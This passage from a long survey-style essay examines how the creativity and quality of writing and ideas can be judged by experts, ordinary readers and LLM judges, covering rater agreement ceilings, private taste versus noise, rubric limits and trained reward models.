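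The evidence on how long this learning takes is weaker still. The experts in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study were graduate students, and quasi-experts judged short stories well in the 2013 study, so learning to judge very short fiction probably doesn't take a career. Ismayilzada and colleagues also cite research in which quasi-experts were as reliable as experts. Learning to judge novels and poetry may take longer, but neither study tested that.

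One reason to think it takes years is that people need time to get to know many works. Someone who reads a novel a week will have read about 520 after ten years. Learning to make art also seems to take years. The psychologist John Hayes studied 76 famous composers and found that only three of their roughly 500 notable works were composed less than ten years after the composer began serious study. This supports the claim only loosely, because judging a symphony may be quicker to learn than writing one.

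Judging well must depend on more than how much someone has read. LLMs learn from far more text than any critic could read in a lifetime, yet the LLM judges rated the stories much as the non-experts did. People who learn to judge also decide what they think of each work, hear others disagree and return to works they misjudged. The need for this practice may explain why reading alone is not enough, but the studies described here didn't test that.

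### What ordinary readers enjoy

If expert judgement is slow to acquire, a benchmark could ask ordinary readers instead. Recent experiments suggest that these readers often prefer machine-written stories. In the main experiment of *Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026), each participant read one short story, written by either a person or an AI system. The researchers told half of the participants that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of its real source.

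The published version had 1,682 participants and used six stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). Participants rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. In two further experiments, 905 people read one story of each kind and did no better than chance at guessing whether a person or an AI had written each. People who reported more expertise with AI guessed better, but people who reported more expertise in literature did not.

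The preference is modest and comes from only six stories, so it may partly reflect which human stories the researchers chose. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) found a slight preference in the same direction when 20 people compared two ChatGPT stories with one by the Italian novelist Alberto Moravia, but the sample is too small to add much. Weisberg attributes her own result to AI writing being clearer and easier to process. The AI stories usually stated their themes, while the human ones left readers to infer them.

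Ordinary readers are also biased. Sears and Weisberg's participants rated both kinds of story higher when they believed a person had written them. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with about 27,000 people, in which readers rated creative writing lower after learning that AI had produced some or all of it. The researchers tried several ways to reduce this bias, with little success. Reader ratings are therefore hard to interpret unless the study hides or controls the authorship labels.

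### Is expert taste only a convention?

A sceptic could reply that experts learn a professional convention rather than a better way of judging. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that people acquire a taste for difficult art through family and schooling, and that this taste marks their social class. High agreement in the Consensual Assessment Technique doesn't refute this, since people who attended similar writing programmes would agree even if their standards were arbitrary (and experts often don't agree). The sceptic could also cite Hume's own essay, where he called it as absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison as to compare a molehill with a mountain. Bunyan is now much more widely read than Addison.

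On this view, readers' enjoyment is an equally good target. The poet Dorothea Lasky took a similar position after an experiment in which readers preferred AI-generated poems to poems by well-known poets, including her own. According to Smithsonian Magazine, she said that if readers enjoyed a poem, "I don't care who wrote it." One participant in that experiment complained that T. S. Eliot's lines made no sense. An expert might explain the lines to the participant, but can't tell them that they enjoyed reading the poem.

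The objection is strong for artistic merit but much weaker for novelty. A reader who calls a plot original when forty earlier stories have the same one is wrong, however much they enjoyed it. Anyone can check those stories, as Hume's bystanders could check the barrel for the key, so knowledge of earlier work is more than a convention.

Literary knowledge may not be what some of these checks require. *Bot or not* found that familiarity with AI, not with literature, helped people identify machine-written stories. An analysis of more than 50,000 AI-generated stories, reported in 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, found that they tend to over-explain their themes and follow tidy, single-track plots. A critic who knows Chekhov well but has read few machine stories may not recognise that pattern, just as viewers who know only paintings would not know what is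 ordinary in a guernica.

A benchmark can therefore legitimately measure enjoyment, as long as the score is called enjoyment and not creativity or artistic merit. For a story-writing app, it may well be the most useful score, and ordinary readers are the right people to provide it. But users of such an app read many stories, whereas participants in the main Villanova experiment read one. A neatly explained theme may please users the first time and bore them by the twentieth, and ratings of single stories can't show that.

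## If experts disagree, what should an automatic judge be compared with?

Researchers usually test an LLM judge by comparing its scores with those of experts, but experts often give the same work different scores. Their disagreement limits how high the correlation can go, however good the judge is. It may also mean that the work has no single correct score, so a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean the judge is better.

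### How much experts agree

Peer review provides much of the evidence, because journals and conferences routinely ask several experts to judge the same manuscript. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 reliability figures from 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean kappa was 0.17, and the mean intraclass correlation was 0.34. An intraclass correlation of 0.34 means that only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between the manuscripts, on average, and the rest came from disagreement between reviewers.

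Even 0.34 may be too high. Studies with more manuscripts found lower agreement, which suggests that small studies tended to be published only when they found high agreement. Giving large studies more weight produced 0.23. Experts can agree more on narrower questions, such as the Torrance tests for short stories, where their average kappa was 0.41.

Choosing more specialised experts may not reduce disagreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed grant reviews from four Norwegian funders and found intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.29 for single reviews. Reviewers with specialist knowledge of an application's topic disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average disagreement, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

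The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested its own reviewing by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed the 2014 experiment, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, reported the 2021 one:

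| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers only one committee accepted | 26% | 23% |
| The same figure if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | about 50% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.58–0.59 |

The committees agreed least about the best papers. If the 2021 conference had accepted only the papers its committees chose to highlight, one committee would have rejected 89% of the other's choices. But the split decisions somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the split papers about them, 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement.

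The two committees agreed much less about originality than about overall quality. In 2014 each reviewer also marked whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact. The committees' averages on this question correlated at only 0.27. A yes-or-no answer is cruder than a ten-point score, which probably explains part of the difference. But of all the questions in these experiments, this one is the most directly about novelty.

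### The ceiling on a perfect judge

Disagreement of this size puts a ceiling on any judge's correlation with experts. Suppose that each reviewer's score is the sum of a shared score, which reflects what reviewers have in common, and a personal deviation:

score = shared score + deviation

If the deviations are unrelated to the shared score and to one another, the reliability *r* of a single reviewer is the shared part of the variance:

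r = Var(shared) / (Var(shared) + Var(deviation))

Now suppose that a perfect judge always gives exactly the shared score. Its covariance with a reviewer's score is Var(shared), because the deviation contributes nothing. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

correlation = Var(shared) / (SD(shared) × SD(score)) = SD(shared) / SD(score) = √r

With Bornmann and colleagues' figure of 0.34, a perfect judge would correlate with a single reviewer at √0.34, or about 0.58.

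Averaging several reviewers raises the ceiling. The shared score stays the same, but the variance of the deviation shrinks to 1/*k* of its size when *k* reviewers contribute. Putting this into the equation for *r* gives the Spearman–Brown formula from the previous section. For three reviewers, the reliability of the average is 3 × 0.34 / (1 + 2 × 0.34) ≈ 0.61, and the ceiling is √0.61 ≈ 0.78. The last column below shows how well one more reviewer of the same kind would do against the same average, which is the square root of the single reviewer's reliability times the average's:

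| Reviewers in the average | Reliability of the average | Ceiling for a perfect judge | One more reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0.50 therefore means different things depending on how many reviewers the judge is compared with. It is 86% of the maximum possible correlation with a single reviewer, but only 55% of the maximum with the average of ten, where another reviewer would do slightly better.

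Real data fit these predictions fairly well. The average scores of two three-reviewer panels should correlate at 0.61, which is the reliability of each average. The NeurIPS committees, which mostly had at least three reviewers per paper, reached 0.55 to 0.59. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) provides a more direct check, with 80 raters who scored 140 items for fluency in a second language. A single rater's reliability was 0.37, which predicts a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the average of all 80. The measured correlation was 0.62.

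The ceiling is much lower for originality. If a NeurIPS committee's average originality score has a reliability of 0.27, even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only √0.27, or about 0.52.

The formula can mislead if raters influence one another. According to Narayanan, the three experts who rated news summaries scored them twice, the second time after seeing one another's first scores. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of the increase may have come from correcting real oversights, but some may have come from conformity, in which case the formula gives too high a ceiling.

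It can also give a ceiling that is too low. In the study by Singh and colleagues, alpha among three volunteers was 0.036 for originality, which would imply a ceiling of about 0.32 on correlation with their average rating. But the LLM judge's rank correlation with that average was 0.44. Alpha counts differences in leniency as disagreement and rank correlation doesn't, so alpha shouldn't be used to calculate a ceiling on rank correlation. With only 100 stories, chance may also have contributed to the gap.

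### Error or taste?

The ceiling calculation treats every deviation from the shared score as error. This is reasonable for body temperature, where two thermometers that differ by three degrees can't both be right, but much less so for a film that one critic loves and another finds cold. Bornmann and colleagues quote researchers who think that too much agreement is a bad sign even in peer review, because it suggests that an editor has picked reviewers who all notice the same things.

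Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores for papers accepted at the 2014 conference and the papers' influence, measured by citations seven years later.

Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) base *The Human Creativity Benchmark* on the view that professional disagreement is often a difference of taste. They presented it at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Most of them work for Contra, a network of independent creative professionals, which also supplied the 28 evaluators. The benchmark covers advertising images, brand images, product videos, landing pages (the first web pages visitors see) and desktop apps. In each domain, four AI models produced work for three phases of a project: finding a direction (ideation), developing it (mockup) and making final corrections (refinement).

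Evaluators didn't know which model had made which work. They compared the four outputs for each prompt in pairs and explained their preferences. Then they rated each output from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence (whether it followed the instructions), usability and visual appeal. Hopkins and colleagues expected "convergence" on prompt adherence, where professionals share standards, and "divergence" on visual appeal, where tastes differ. They expected usability to fall in between.

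Evaluators agreed more on prompt adherence than on visual appeal. They also tended to agree about plain failures such as illegible text, and to cite personal preference once a work was technically competent. For example, one advertising image received scores from 1 to 4 for visual appeal. One evaluator called it "editorial and stylish", and another thought it looked cheap.

Agreement also changed from phase to phase. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings:

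| Domain | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Landing pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

Between ideation and refinement, evaluators of advertising images talked more about things they could check, such as typography, which rose from 3% to about 34% of the topics they mentioned. Evaluators of landing pages talked less about such things. By refinement, all four models produced acceptable pages, and evaluators justified their rankings by personal preference.

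Hopkins and colleagues conclude that a single quality score hides where models should be correct and where they should adapt to the user's taste. As further evidence, they report that no model led all three phases in any domain. But in their table of win rates, Gemini 3 Image ranks first in all three phases for brand images.

The comments are good evidence that some of the disagreement was taste, since evaluators gave intelligible reasons for opposite verdicts. The agreement figures are weaker evidence, because agreement also falls when works become more similar in quality. Suppose the shared scores and the deviations both have a variance of 1, so reliability is 0.5. If the works improve and the variance of the shared scores falls to 0.25, reliability falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, although nobody has changed how they judge. This may have happened with the landing pages, where the four models'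 ratings did not differ significantly in either of the later phases. Similarly, one of the Norwegian funders had the lowest intraclass correlation because its applications all scored much alike, even though its reviewers' scores for the same application were closer together than at any other funder.

Hopkins and colleagues also report no repeat ratings by the same person, so the scores may not reflect settled tastes. An evaluator who gave an image a 2 might have given it a 4 the following week. The study is small too, with about five evaluators per domain.

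### Separating taste from noise

In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Leder, Goller and colleagues asked 95 women, none of them art experts, to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, and to rate them all again a week later. Half of the women rated according to their own taste, and half according to what they thought other people would like.

Repeat ratings make it possible to split the deviation into private taste, which stays the same from week to week, and noise, which doesn't. Leaving aside differences in leniency:

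correlation between two people = Var(shared) / Var(total)

correlation of one person with themselves = (Var(shared) + Var(private)) / Var(total)

private share of stable taste = 1 − (correlation between two people / correlation of one person with themselves)

For the artworks, a woman's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71 on average, but the ratings of two different women correlated at only about 0.20. The private share is therefore about 1 − 0.20/0.71 = 0.72. Leder and colleagues' fuller analysis gives 0.74 for women who followed their own taste. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people judged faces for other qualities, and the same calculation gives very different results:

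| Judgement | One person, twice | Two people | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of an unfamiliar face | 0.87 | 0.79 | about a tenth |
| Attractiveness of a face | 0.80 | 0.48–0.58 | about a third |
| Dominance of a face | 0.62 | 0.37 | about two-fifths |
| Liking for an abstract artwork | 0.71 | 0.19–0.21 | almost three-quarters |

Averaging the ratings hides this difference. Cronbach's alpha for the artworks was 0.92 because about 47 women in each group rated them, and for 47 people the Spearman–Brown formula turns a correlation of 0.20 between raters into an alpha of 0.92. A benchmark builder who saw only the alpha would think the women largely agreed.

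By these figures, a judge that perfectly tracked the shared taste in abstract art would correlate with an individual woman's ratings at only √0.20, or about 0.45. A judge that also accounted for her private taste could reach √0.71, or about 0.84. The results may not apply to experts judging the merit of stories, because these women were not experts and rated only how much they liked the pictures.

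Studies of peer review make the same distinction under different names. Hesselberg and colleagues, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, call one reviewer's particular reaction to one application "pattern noise" and day-to-day changes in a reviewer's judgments "occasion noise". Pattern noise is statistically the same as private taste. It counts as a fault only if the quality being judged has a right answer, and the statistics can't show whether it does.

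### What to measure when a judge scores badly

A low correlation between a judge and a human rater can come from a poor judge, from noisy raters or from a quality that people legitimately see differently. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | One rater, twice | Two raters | Judge and the average of many raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judge | High | High | Low |
| Noisy raters | Low | Low | High |
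| Differences of taste | High | Low | High, if the judge tracks the shared part |

Recruiting more raters can reveal a poor automatic judge, but it can't separate noise from differences in taste, because averaging the scores removes both. To separate them, some raters have to score some works twice, preferably far enough apart that they have forgotten their first scores. Disagreement can also have several causes at once. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, listeners' repeat ratings correlated at only 0.49, and 59–75% of the stable differences in ratings reflected individual rather than shared taste.

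A stable disagreement about novelty may also arise because one reviewer knows something the other doesn't. In some of the split decisions at NeurIPS in 2021, one committee had found a serious problem, such as very similar earlier work, that the other had missed. Repeat ratings would make this look like a difference in taste, because a reviewer who doesn't know the earlier paper will call the idea new both times. Researchers can test for this by showing both reviewers the earlier paper and asking them to score the idea again. If their scores converge, the disagreement was about facts.

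Raters may also disagree because they understood the question differently. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how a rater interprets the instructions. One reader may take "creative" to mean unusual, and another may take it to mean unusual and good. Researchers can let raters mark every score they consider reasonable, then check whether the judge's score is among them.

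The judge and a human should also be compared with the same standard. In the peer-review example, a judge exactly as good as one reviewer would correlate at 0.45 with the average of three reviewers, while two reviewers correlate with each other at 0.34. The judge would seem to beat the humans only because the average is a less noisy standard than a single reviewer. It should instead be compared with a fourth reviewer, who would also correlate at 0.45 with the average. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that pooled human labels often make LLM judges appear to match or surpass people when the human raters disagree. It therefore compares judges with matched human baselines, separately for items with different levels of consensus.

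None of these checks shows that the panel is measuring the right quality. Narayanan's judge agreed with experts but hardly at all with paid online workers. Yet for the coherence of the summaries, both groups' average scores were reliable enough to put the ceiling on a judge's agreement at about 0.9. Depending on the quality rated, 18–34% of the variation in the experts' average scores came from which of 16 systems had written the summary. For the workers it was about 1%, no more than chance would produce, so their scores would have been useless for ranking the systems. Benchmark designers can run the same check on their own human ratings before testing a judge against them.

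## Can expert standards be written down, or learned from examples?

To make an automatic judge apply experts' standards, a benchmark builder can write the standards into a rubric or train a model on verdicts that people have already given. Rubrics work for some criteria, such as whether a joke has a set-up and a punchline, but not for all. On material similar to their training data, trained models usually predict human preferences better than models without this training. But the gain is often smaller than it appears from the headline figures, and the models may not learn experts' taste.

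### Sibley's argument against rules

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), Frank Sibley argued that no set of rules can settle whether a work has an aesthetic quality. He separated descriptions that anyone with normal senses and intelligence can check, such as "pale", "curved" or "rhyming", from aesthetic descriptions such as "delicate", "garish" or "moving", which require taste to apply. He accepted that aesthetic qualities depend on checkable features. A vase may be delicate because of its pale glaze and thin curves, and a darker glaze might spoil the effect. But he argued that no list of checkable features, however long, can guarantee that an aesthetic term applies.

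Aesthetic terms such as "delicate" can't be defined by a list of features, even loosely, because a feature that helps one work can harm another. Regular metre can make one poem powerful and another monotonous, and a pale glaze can make a vase delicate or insipid. Most other terms are easier to define. A figure is square if it has four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" is looser, since no single ability is required, but each one counts in a person's favour and having enough of them is sufficient. Sibley thought that rules could at most exclude an aesthetic quality. For instance, a painting made up entirely of pale greys can't be garish.

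If Sibley was right, rubric items that are easy to check, such as "uses regular metre", don't reliably indicate a good poem. An item like "the metre gives the poem power" is closer to what matters, but a judge needs taste to apply it. The test Chakrabarty and colleagues used of whether a story's ending feels "natural and earned" has the same problem. Their experts agreed moderately when they applied it, but GPT-4's answers matched the experts' no better than chance.

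The philosopher Peter Kivy replied in *Speaking of Art* (1973) that some aesthetic terms do have sufficient conditions. "Unified" is a plausible case. If every theme in a symphony develops from the same four notes, it is hard to deny that the symphony has some unity. This reply is less convincing for "delicate", and a unified symphony can still be dull. But a rubric can have exceptions and still be right often enough to be useful, and experiments can measure how often it is right.

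### Passing a criterion from one model to another

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested how well LLMs can convey a criterion to one another. Suppose the criterion is that a joke ends with a surprise. One model, the sender, gets this as a written instruction and labels a set of jokes "yes" or "no". Another, the receiver, sees some of the labelled jokes but not the instruction, and writes an instruction that would produce the same labels. The sender then applies both instructions to jokes the receiver hasn't seen. If the two sets of labels match, the receiver has recovered the criterion. Comparing labels is safer than comparing the wording of the instructions, because a receiver could write something that sounds right without being able to apply it.

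The researchers measured the match in bits of mutual information, which is how much one set of labels reveals about the other. If each instruction labels half of the jokes "yes", and the two agree on a share *a* of them, the formula is:

mutual information = 1 + a × log₂ a + (1 − a) × log₂ (1 − a)

Perfect agreement gives 1 bit and chance agreement (*a* = 0.5) gives 0. Agreement on 80% of the jokes gives only 0.28 bits, so small numbers are normal on this scale.

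The procedure tests whether a sender can convey a criterion, but it doesn't test whether the sender understood it correctly. If a sender calls every long joke surprising, the receiver may recover that mistaken rule perfectly. On tasks with human labels, Spangher and colleagues found that instructions that were easier to recover also tended to produce more accurate labels, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.68, so the measure gives some indication of whether a rule is correct.

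The study covered 1,270 criteria from eight fields, including humour, creative writing and peer review. To see how performance changes as models improve, Spangher and colleagues tested 14 open models from five families and plotted their scores against their general capability. In this part of the study, a model's score depended on how closely its labels agreed with the consensus of the other models. The researchers compared the scores with those for simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. This produced three groups:

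| Group | Number of criteria | Scores as models improve | Typical criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | 321 | Level off at or above the simple-rule level | Local patterns, such as set-up and punchline |
| Rising | 884 | Still climbing at the strongest model | Structure of a whole text, such as a coherent fictional world |
| Bounded | 65 | Level off below the simple-rule level | Identity and social groups, such as a comic persona |

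Only a quarter of the criteria had reached the simple-rule level. For the 70% in the rising group, success is only a forecast from the shape of a curve. The description of the bounded group is also loose, since identity and social groups accounted for only 23% of it, though this was a larger share than in the other groups.

### Where the limit comes from

A bounded criterion might be impossible to put into words, or it might be too hard for these models. To find out, Spangher and colleagues searched for published studies of how well people agree on the same criteria. They found studies for 37 of the 65 criteria, and on 28 of these (76%) people agreed at least moderately, with a coefficient of 0.40 or more. For example, annotators reached a kappa of 0.72 on whom a dark-humour meme targets. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the limit depends on the models tested, not on the criteria.

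This conclusion is reasonable, but the 76% is weaker evidence than it looks. There was no human study for the other 28 criteria, and many of the studies measured something only loosely related to the criterion. For "concrete imagery and vivid specificity", the closest study had people rate how concrete single words are. The highest agreement came mostly from trained coders who followed a detailed written codebook. This is good evidence that people can share some standards through writing, but weaker evidence that they can do so for the qualities creativity benchmarks need most. Three comedians who rated the originality of jokes had a kappa of only 0.19. When readers chose which of two passages better imitated an author's style, kappa was 0.54 to 0.58 for trained readers and 0.10 to 0.26 for others.

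Some of the limit came from the test material. Humour accounted for 41 of the 65 bounded criteria, and the models had applied them to short Reddit jokes by unnamed authors. A one-line joke can't show a persona that a comedian keeps up over many performances, and it rarely has room for a full parody. When the researchers switched to longer pieces from the humour magazine McSweeney's, average recovery of the bounded criteria in one model rose from 0.022 to 0.064 bits, while recovery of a comparison group fell from 0.056 to 0.045. The bounded criteria therefore did at least as well as the others once the texts contained what they described. Even 0.064 bits is low, though, since with evenly split labels it would mean the two instructions agreed on only about 65% of the texts.

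GPT-5.6, a stronger model, stayed below the simple-rule level on all 65 bounded criteria, but also on 64 of 65 comparison criteria, with a median score of 0.31 for both groups. This makes it hard to tell whether better models would help with bounded criteria. GPT-5.6 was more accurate on the simple rules than any of the 14 original models, so it may have scored low because it applied the criteria more exactly than the weaker models whose consensus served as the standard.

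Adding a few labelled examples to a prompt that already states the criterion helps little. When Spangher and colleagues added four labelled examples to the instructions for 449 criteria, recovery rose by 0.006 bits for two of the models and fell slightly for three smaller ones. Showing the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help either. Training on thousands of examples is a different method, because it changes the model itself.

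### The Bradley–Terry model

Judges trained on comparisons commonly use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each work a single score, *r*, and assumes that the chance of one work beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = e^r_A / (e^r_A + e^r_B) = σ( r_A − r_B )

The training loss for reward models given in the first section is the negative logarithm of this probability for the work that people preferred. Suppose a model gives story A a score of 1.2 and story B a score of 0.4, but readers preferred B. The model had given B a chance of σ(0.4 − 1.2) = 0.31, so the loss is −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17. To reduce the loss, training raises B's score and lowers A's, both in proportion to the probability that the model wrongly gave to A, which is 0.69. If the step size is 0.5, each score moves by 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.345:

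new r_B = 0.4 + 0.345 = 0.745

new r_A = 1.2 − 0.345 = 0.855

The model now gives B a chance of σ(−0.11) = 0.47. It still ranks A slightly higher, but another similar verdict would put B ahead.

Training a reward model adjusts the network that computes all its scores, so one verdict also changes the scores of other stories with similar features. The model can therefore score a story that nobody has judged, but it may also learn to reward any feature that winning stories happened to share, such as length.

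You can't tell from a single score why people disagreed. If 60% of experts prefer A to B, the fitted difference between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, whether every expert was nearly undecided or the panel was split into two camps with strong and opposite tastes.

### The taste of Reddit voters

Fein and colleagues trained the reward model that reached 78% accuracy on Reddit votes, against 73% for the best untrained judge. The quality of the training pairs mattered more than their number. A small model levelled off at 65% when trained on 395,000 pairs selected without regard to when the stories were posted. Another levelled off at 70% and mostly chose the longer story when trained on 1.03 million pairs selected with posting time taken into account but not balanced for length. The final training set contained fewer than 44,000 pairs.

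Fein and colleagues also trained models that chose a story by generating text, and found that writing out reasons did not help. The best model that answered immediately predicted about 78% of the votes correctly, but accuracy fell to 72% when they trained such models to write an explanation first. The qualities voters liked may be hard to express, or the models may have learned poor reasons, since GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations used in training and predicted only 70% of the votes when used as a judge.

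The voters were Reddit users, not experts. Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. They also read 50 pairs from the test set and found that the winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. A quiet story that a literary magazine would publish might do badly by this standard.

The researchers tested whether the reward model's learned preferences carried over to new material. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 paid online workers then compared them. The workers preferred the story picked as best 57% of the time and the one picked as worst 41%. The best untrained judge did no better than chance.

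The result is weaker than it sounds, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest to tell apart. Some of the drop from 78% probably comes from comparing the model with individual workers, whose choices are noisier than vote totals. Some may also come from the change in stories, since the model learned from human writing but was ranking stories by two LLMs.

### Training without human verdicts

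Votes are available for only a few kinds of writing, so Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Text Creativity Across Diverse Domains*, trained a judge mainly on labels not given by people. Their dataset, CreataSet, starts with about 113,000 prompts and responses in 87 subject areas, including poetry, lyrics, humour and everyday questions. Most of the text is in Chinese. LLMs then wrote more than a million further responses to the same prompts.

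The researchers ranked these responses by assuming that stronger models write more creative responses than weaker ones, and that prompts asking for creativity produce more creative responses than ordinary prompts. Three annotators checked a sample and agreed with the first assumption in 86.6% of cases and the second in 81.4%. The researchers ranked the original responses, many of them written by people, as the most creative.

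For the test set, 30 annotators from 18 academic majors rated responses for creativity on a four-point scale. The larger version of the trained judge, CrEval, agreed with their verdicts on 76.2% of pairs. Cao and colleagues emphasise that this is 18.7% better than the 64.2% achieved by GPT-4o, which was not trained for the task. But the best alternative, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also untrained and reached 74.0%, only about two percentage points below CrEval. The untrained judges are also much older than today's best models.

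The taste in the test set is that of an average of 30 people, not of poets or comedians. The reliability of that average was 0.92, which sounds excellent. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards gives the reliability of one annotator:

r = 0.92 / (30 − 29 × 0.92) ≈ 0.28

If all 30 rated each response, any one person's rating was therefore a poor guide to the group's verdict. In a smaller experiment, seeing the prompts helped people agree. Three annotators compared 400 pairs of texts, first without the prompts and then with them, and their intraclass correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.75. For example, "Your neighbor's alarm" is hardly creative on its own, but it is funny as an answer to the question of what else wakes you up besides an alarm.

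The training labels may have encouraged a shortcut. If human responses usually rank above machine ones, a judge can do well by detecting machine text, as the Creativity Index does. The results on three outside datasets give some reason for concern. The table compares the smaller version of CrEval with whichever untrained model agreed most with the labels:

| Dataset | Number of pairs | CrEval | Best untrained model |
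|---|---|---|---|
| Human and machine stories from Chakrabarty and colleagues | 36 | 64% | 75% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Reddit stories from WritingPrompts | 213 | 46% | 56% (o3) |
| Unusual uses for a bowl | 541 | 78% | 85% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

CrEval did better than most models of its size, and it came first on the bowl task by a different measure, the F1 score. But these results don't support using it instead of a strong general model on unfamiliar material.

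### Verdicts from thousands of scientists

The largest attempt to learn the standards of actual experts is *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It started with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. An LLM extracted the scientific puzzle and its background from each preprint but left out the authors' hypotheses. A pool of 26 models and model versions then generated hypotheses from only the puzzle and background.

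Each author who took part received five of the resulting hypotheses and rated each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. In all, 6,749 scientists took part, about 6% of those invited. After exclusions, 5,259 provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Bao and colleagues found no sign that participants differed from the other invited scientists in career length, publications, citations or earlier work with AI.

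Authors who have just written a paper about a puzzle know its literature better than almost anyone, but they aren't neutral. They rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but more probable, and were more willing to pursue them. They also knew that AI had generated the hypotheses. The instructions defined novelty narrowly, as adding something beyond the puzzle and background rather than departing from all earlier research.

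Bao and colleagues asked three untrained judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research) to rate the same hypotheses with the same rubric. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality. The judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, whereas scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

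A correlation of 0.35 is low, but the highest achievable correlation was probably well below 1 because each hypothesis had only one human rater. If these raters were as reliable as the journal reviewers in Bornmann and colleagues' analysis, even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.58. The three judges are models from 2025, so newer ones may come closer.

The researchers then trained a reward model on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. They used the Bradley–Terry loss with an added term that asks for a larger difference in scores when the scientist's ratings were further apart. The table shows how often each method chose the hypothesis that the scientist considered more novel:

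| Method | Correct on novelty |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring each hypothesis separately | 30% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each hypothesis separately | 43% |
| Best existing reward model | 51% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two directly | 61% |
| New reward model for all fields | 62–63% |
| New reward model for biology, tested on biology | 69% |

The first two figures are below the 50% expected from guessing because those judges often gave both hypotheses nearly the same score. Standard text metrics, including n-gram novelty, perplexity and embedding distance, performed close to chance. The new models did much better than these methods, but o4-mini Deep Research did almost as well as the all-field model when it compared the hypotheses directly. The trained model's clearer advantage is stability. The direct judges' verdicts changed when the researchers reworded the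 question without changing its meaning, as Sternlicht and colleagues also found with research ideas.

Specialised models did better than the all-field model only where there was enough data. On novelty, the biology model scored 69% against the all-field model's 63%, and the medicine model scored 67% against 62%. The social science model was only about a point and a half better. In chemistry, which supplied 3% of the preprints, the specialised model did worse, scoring 60% against 63%.

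### The comparison with conference reviewers

Bao and colleagues say that their reward models exceed the agreement between human reviewers, which they put at 61% based on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They took pairs of submissions where, for example, one paper's Reviewer 1 gave a higher score than the other paper's Reviewer 1, and checked how often the papers' second reviewers ranked them in the same order.

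The reviewers' 61% agreement is a poor benchmark for the reward models, partly because the reviewers scored full papers, mostly for computer science conferences, whereas the scientists rated short hypotheses from other fields. The reviewer in a given position also differed from paper to paper, so a strict reviewer on one paper and a lenient one on the other could reverse their order. A single scientist rated both hypotheses in each pair, with the same strictness. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that changing reviewers should lower agreement.

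Even on the same material, a judge could beat 61% without being a better expert than the reviewers. If scores follow a normal distribution and a single reviewer has reliability *r*, two reviewers put a random pair in the same order with this probability:

P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

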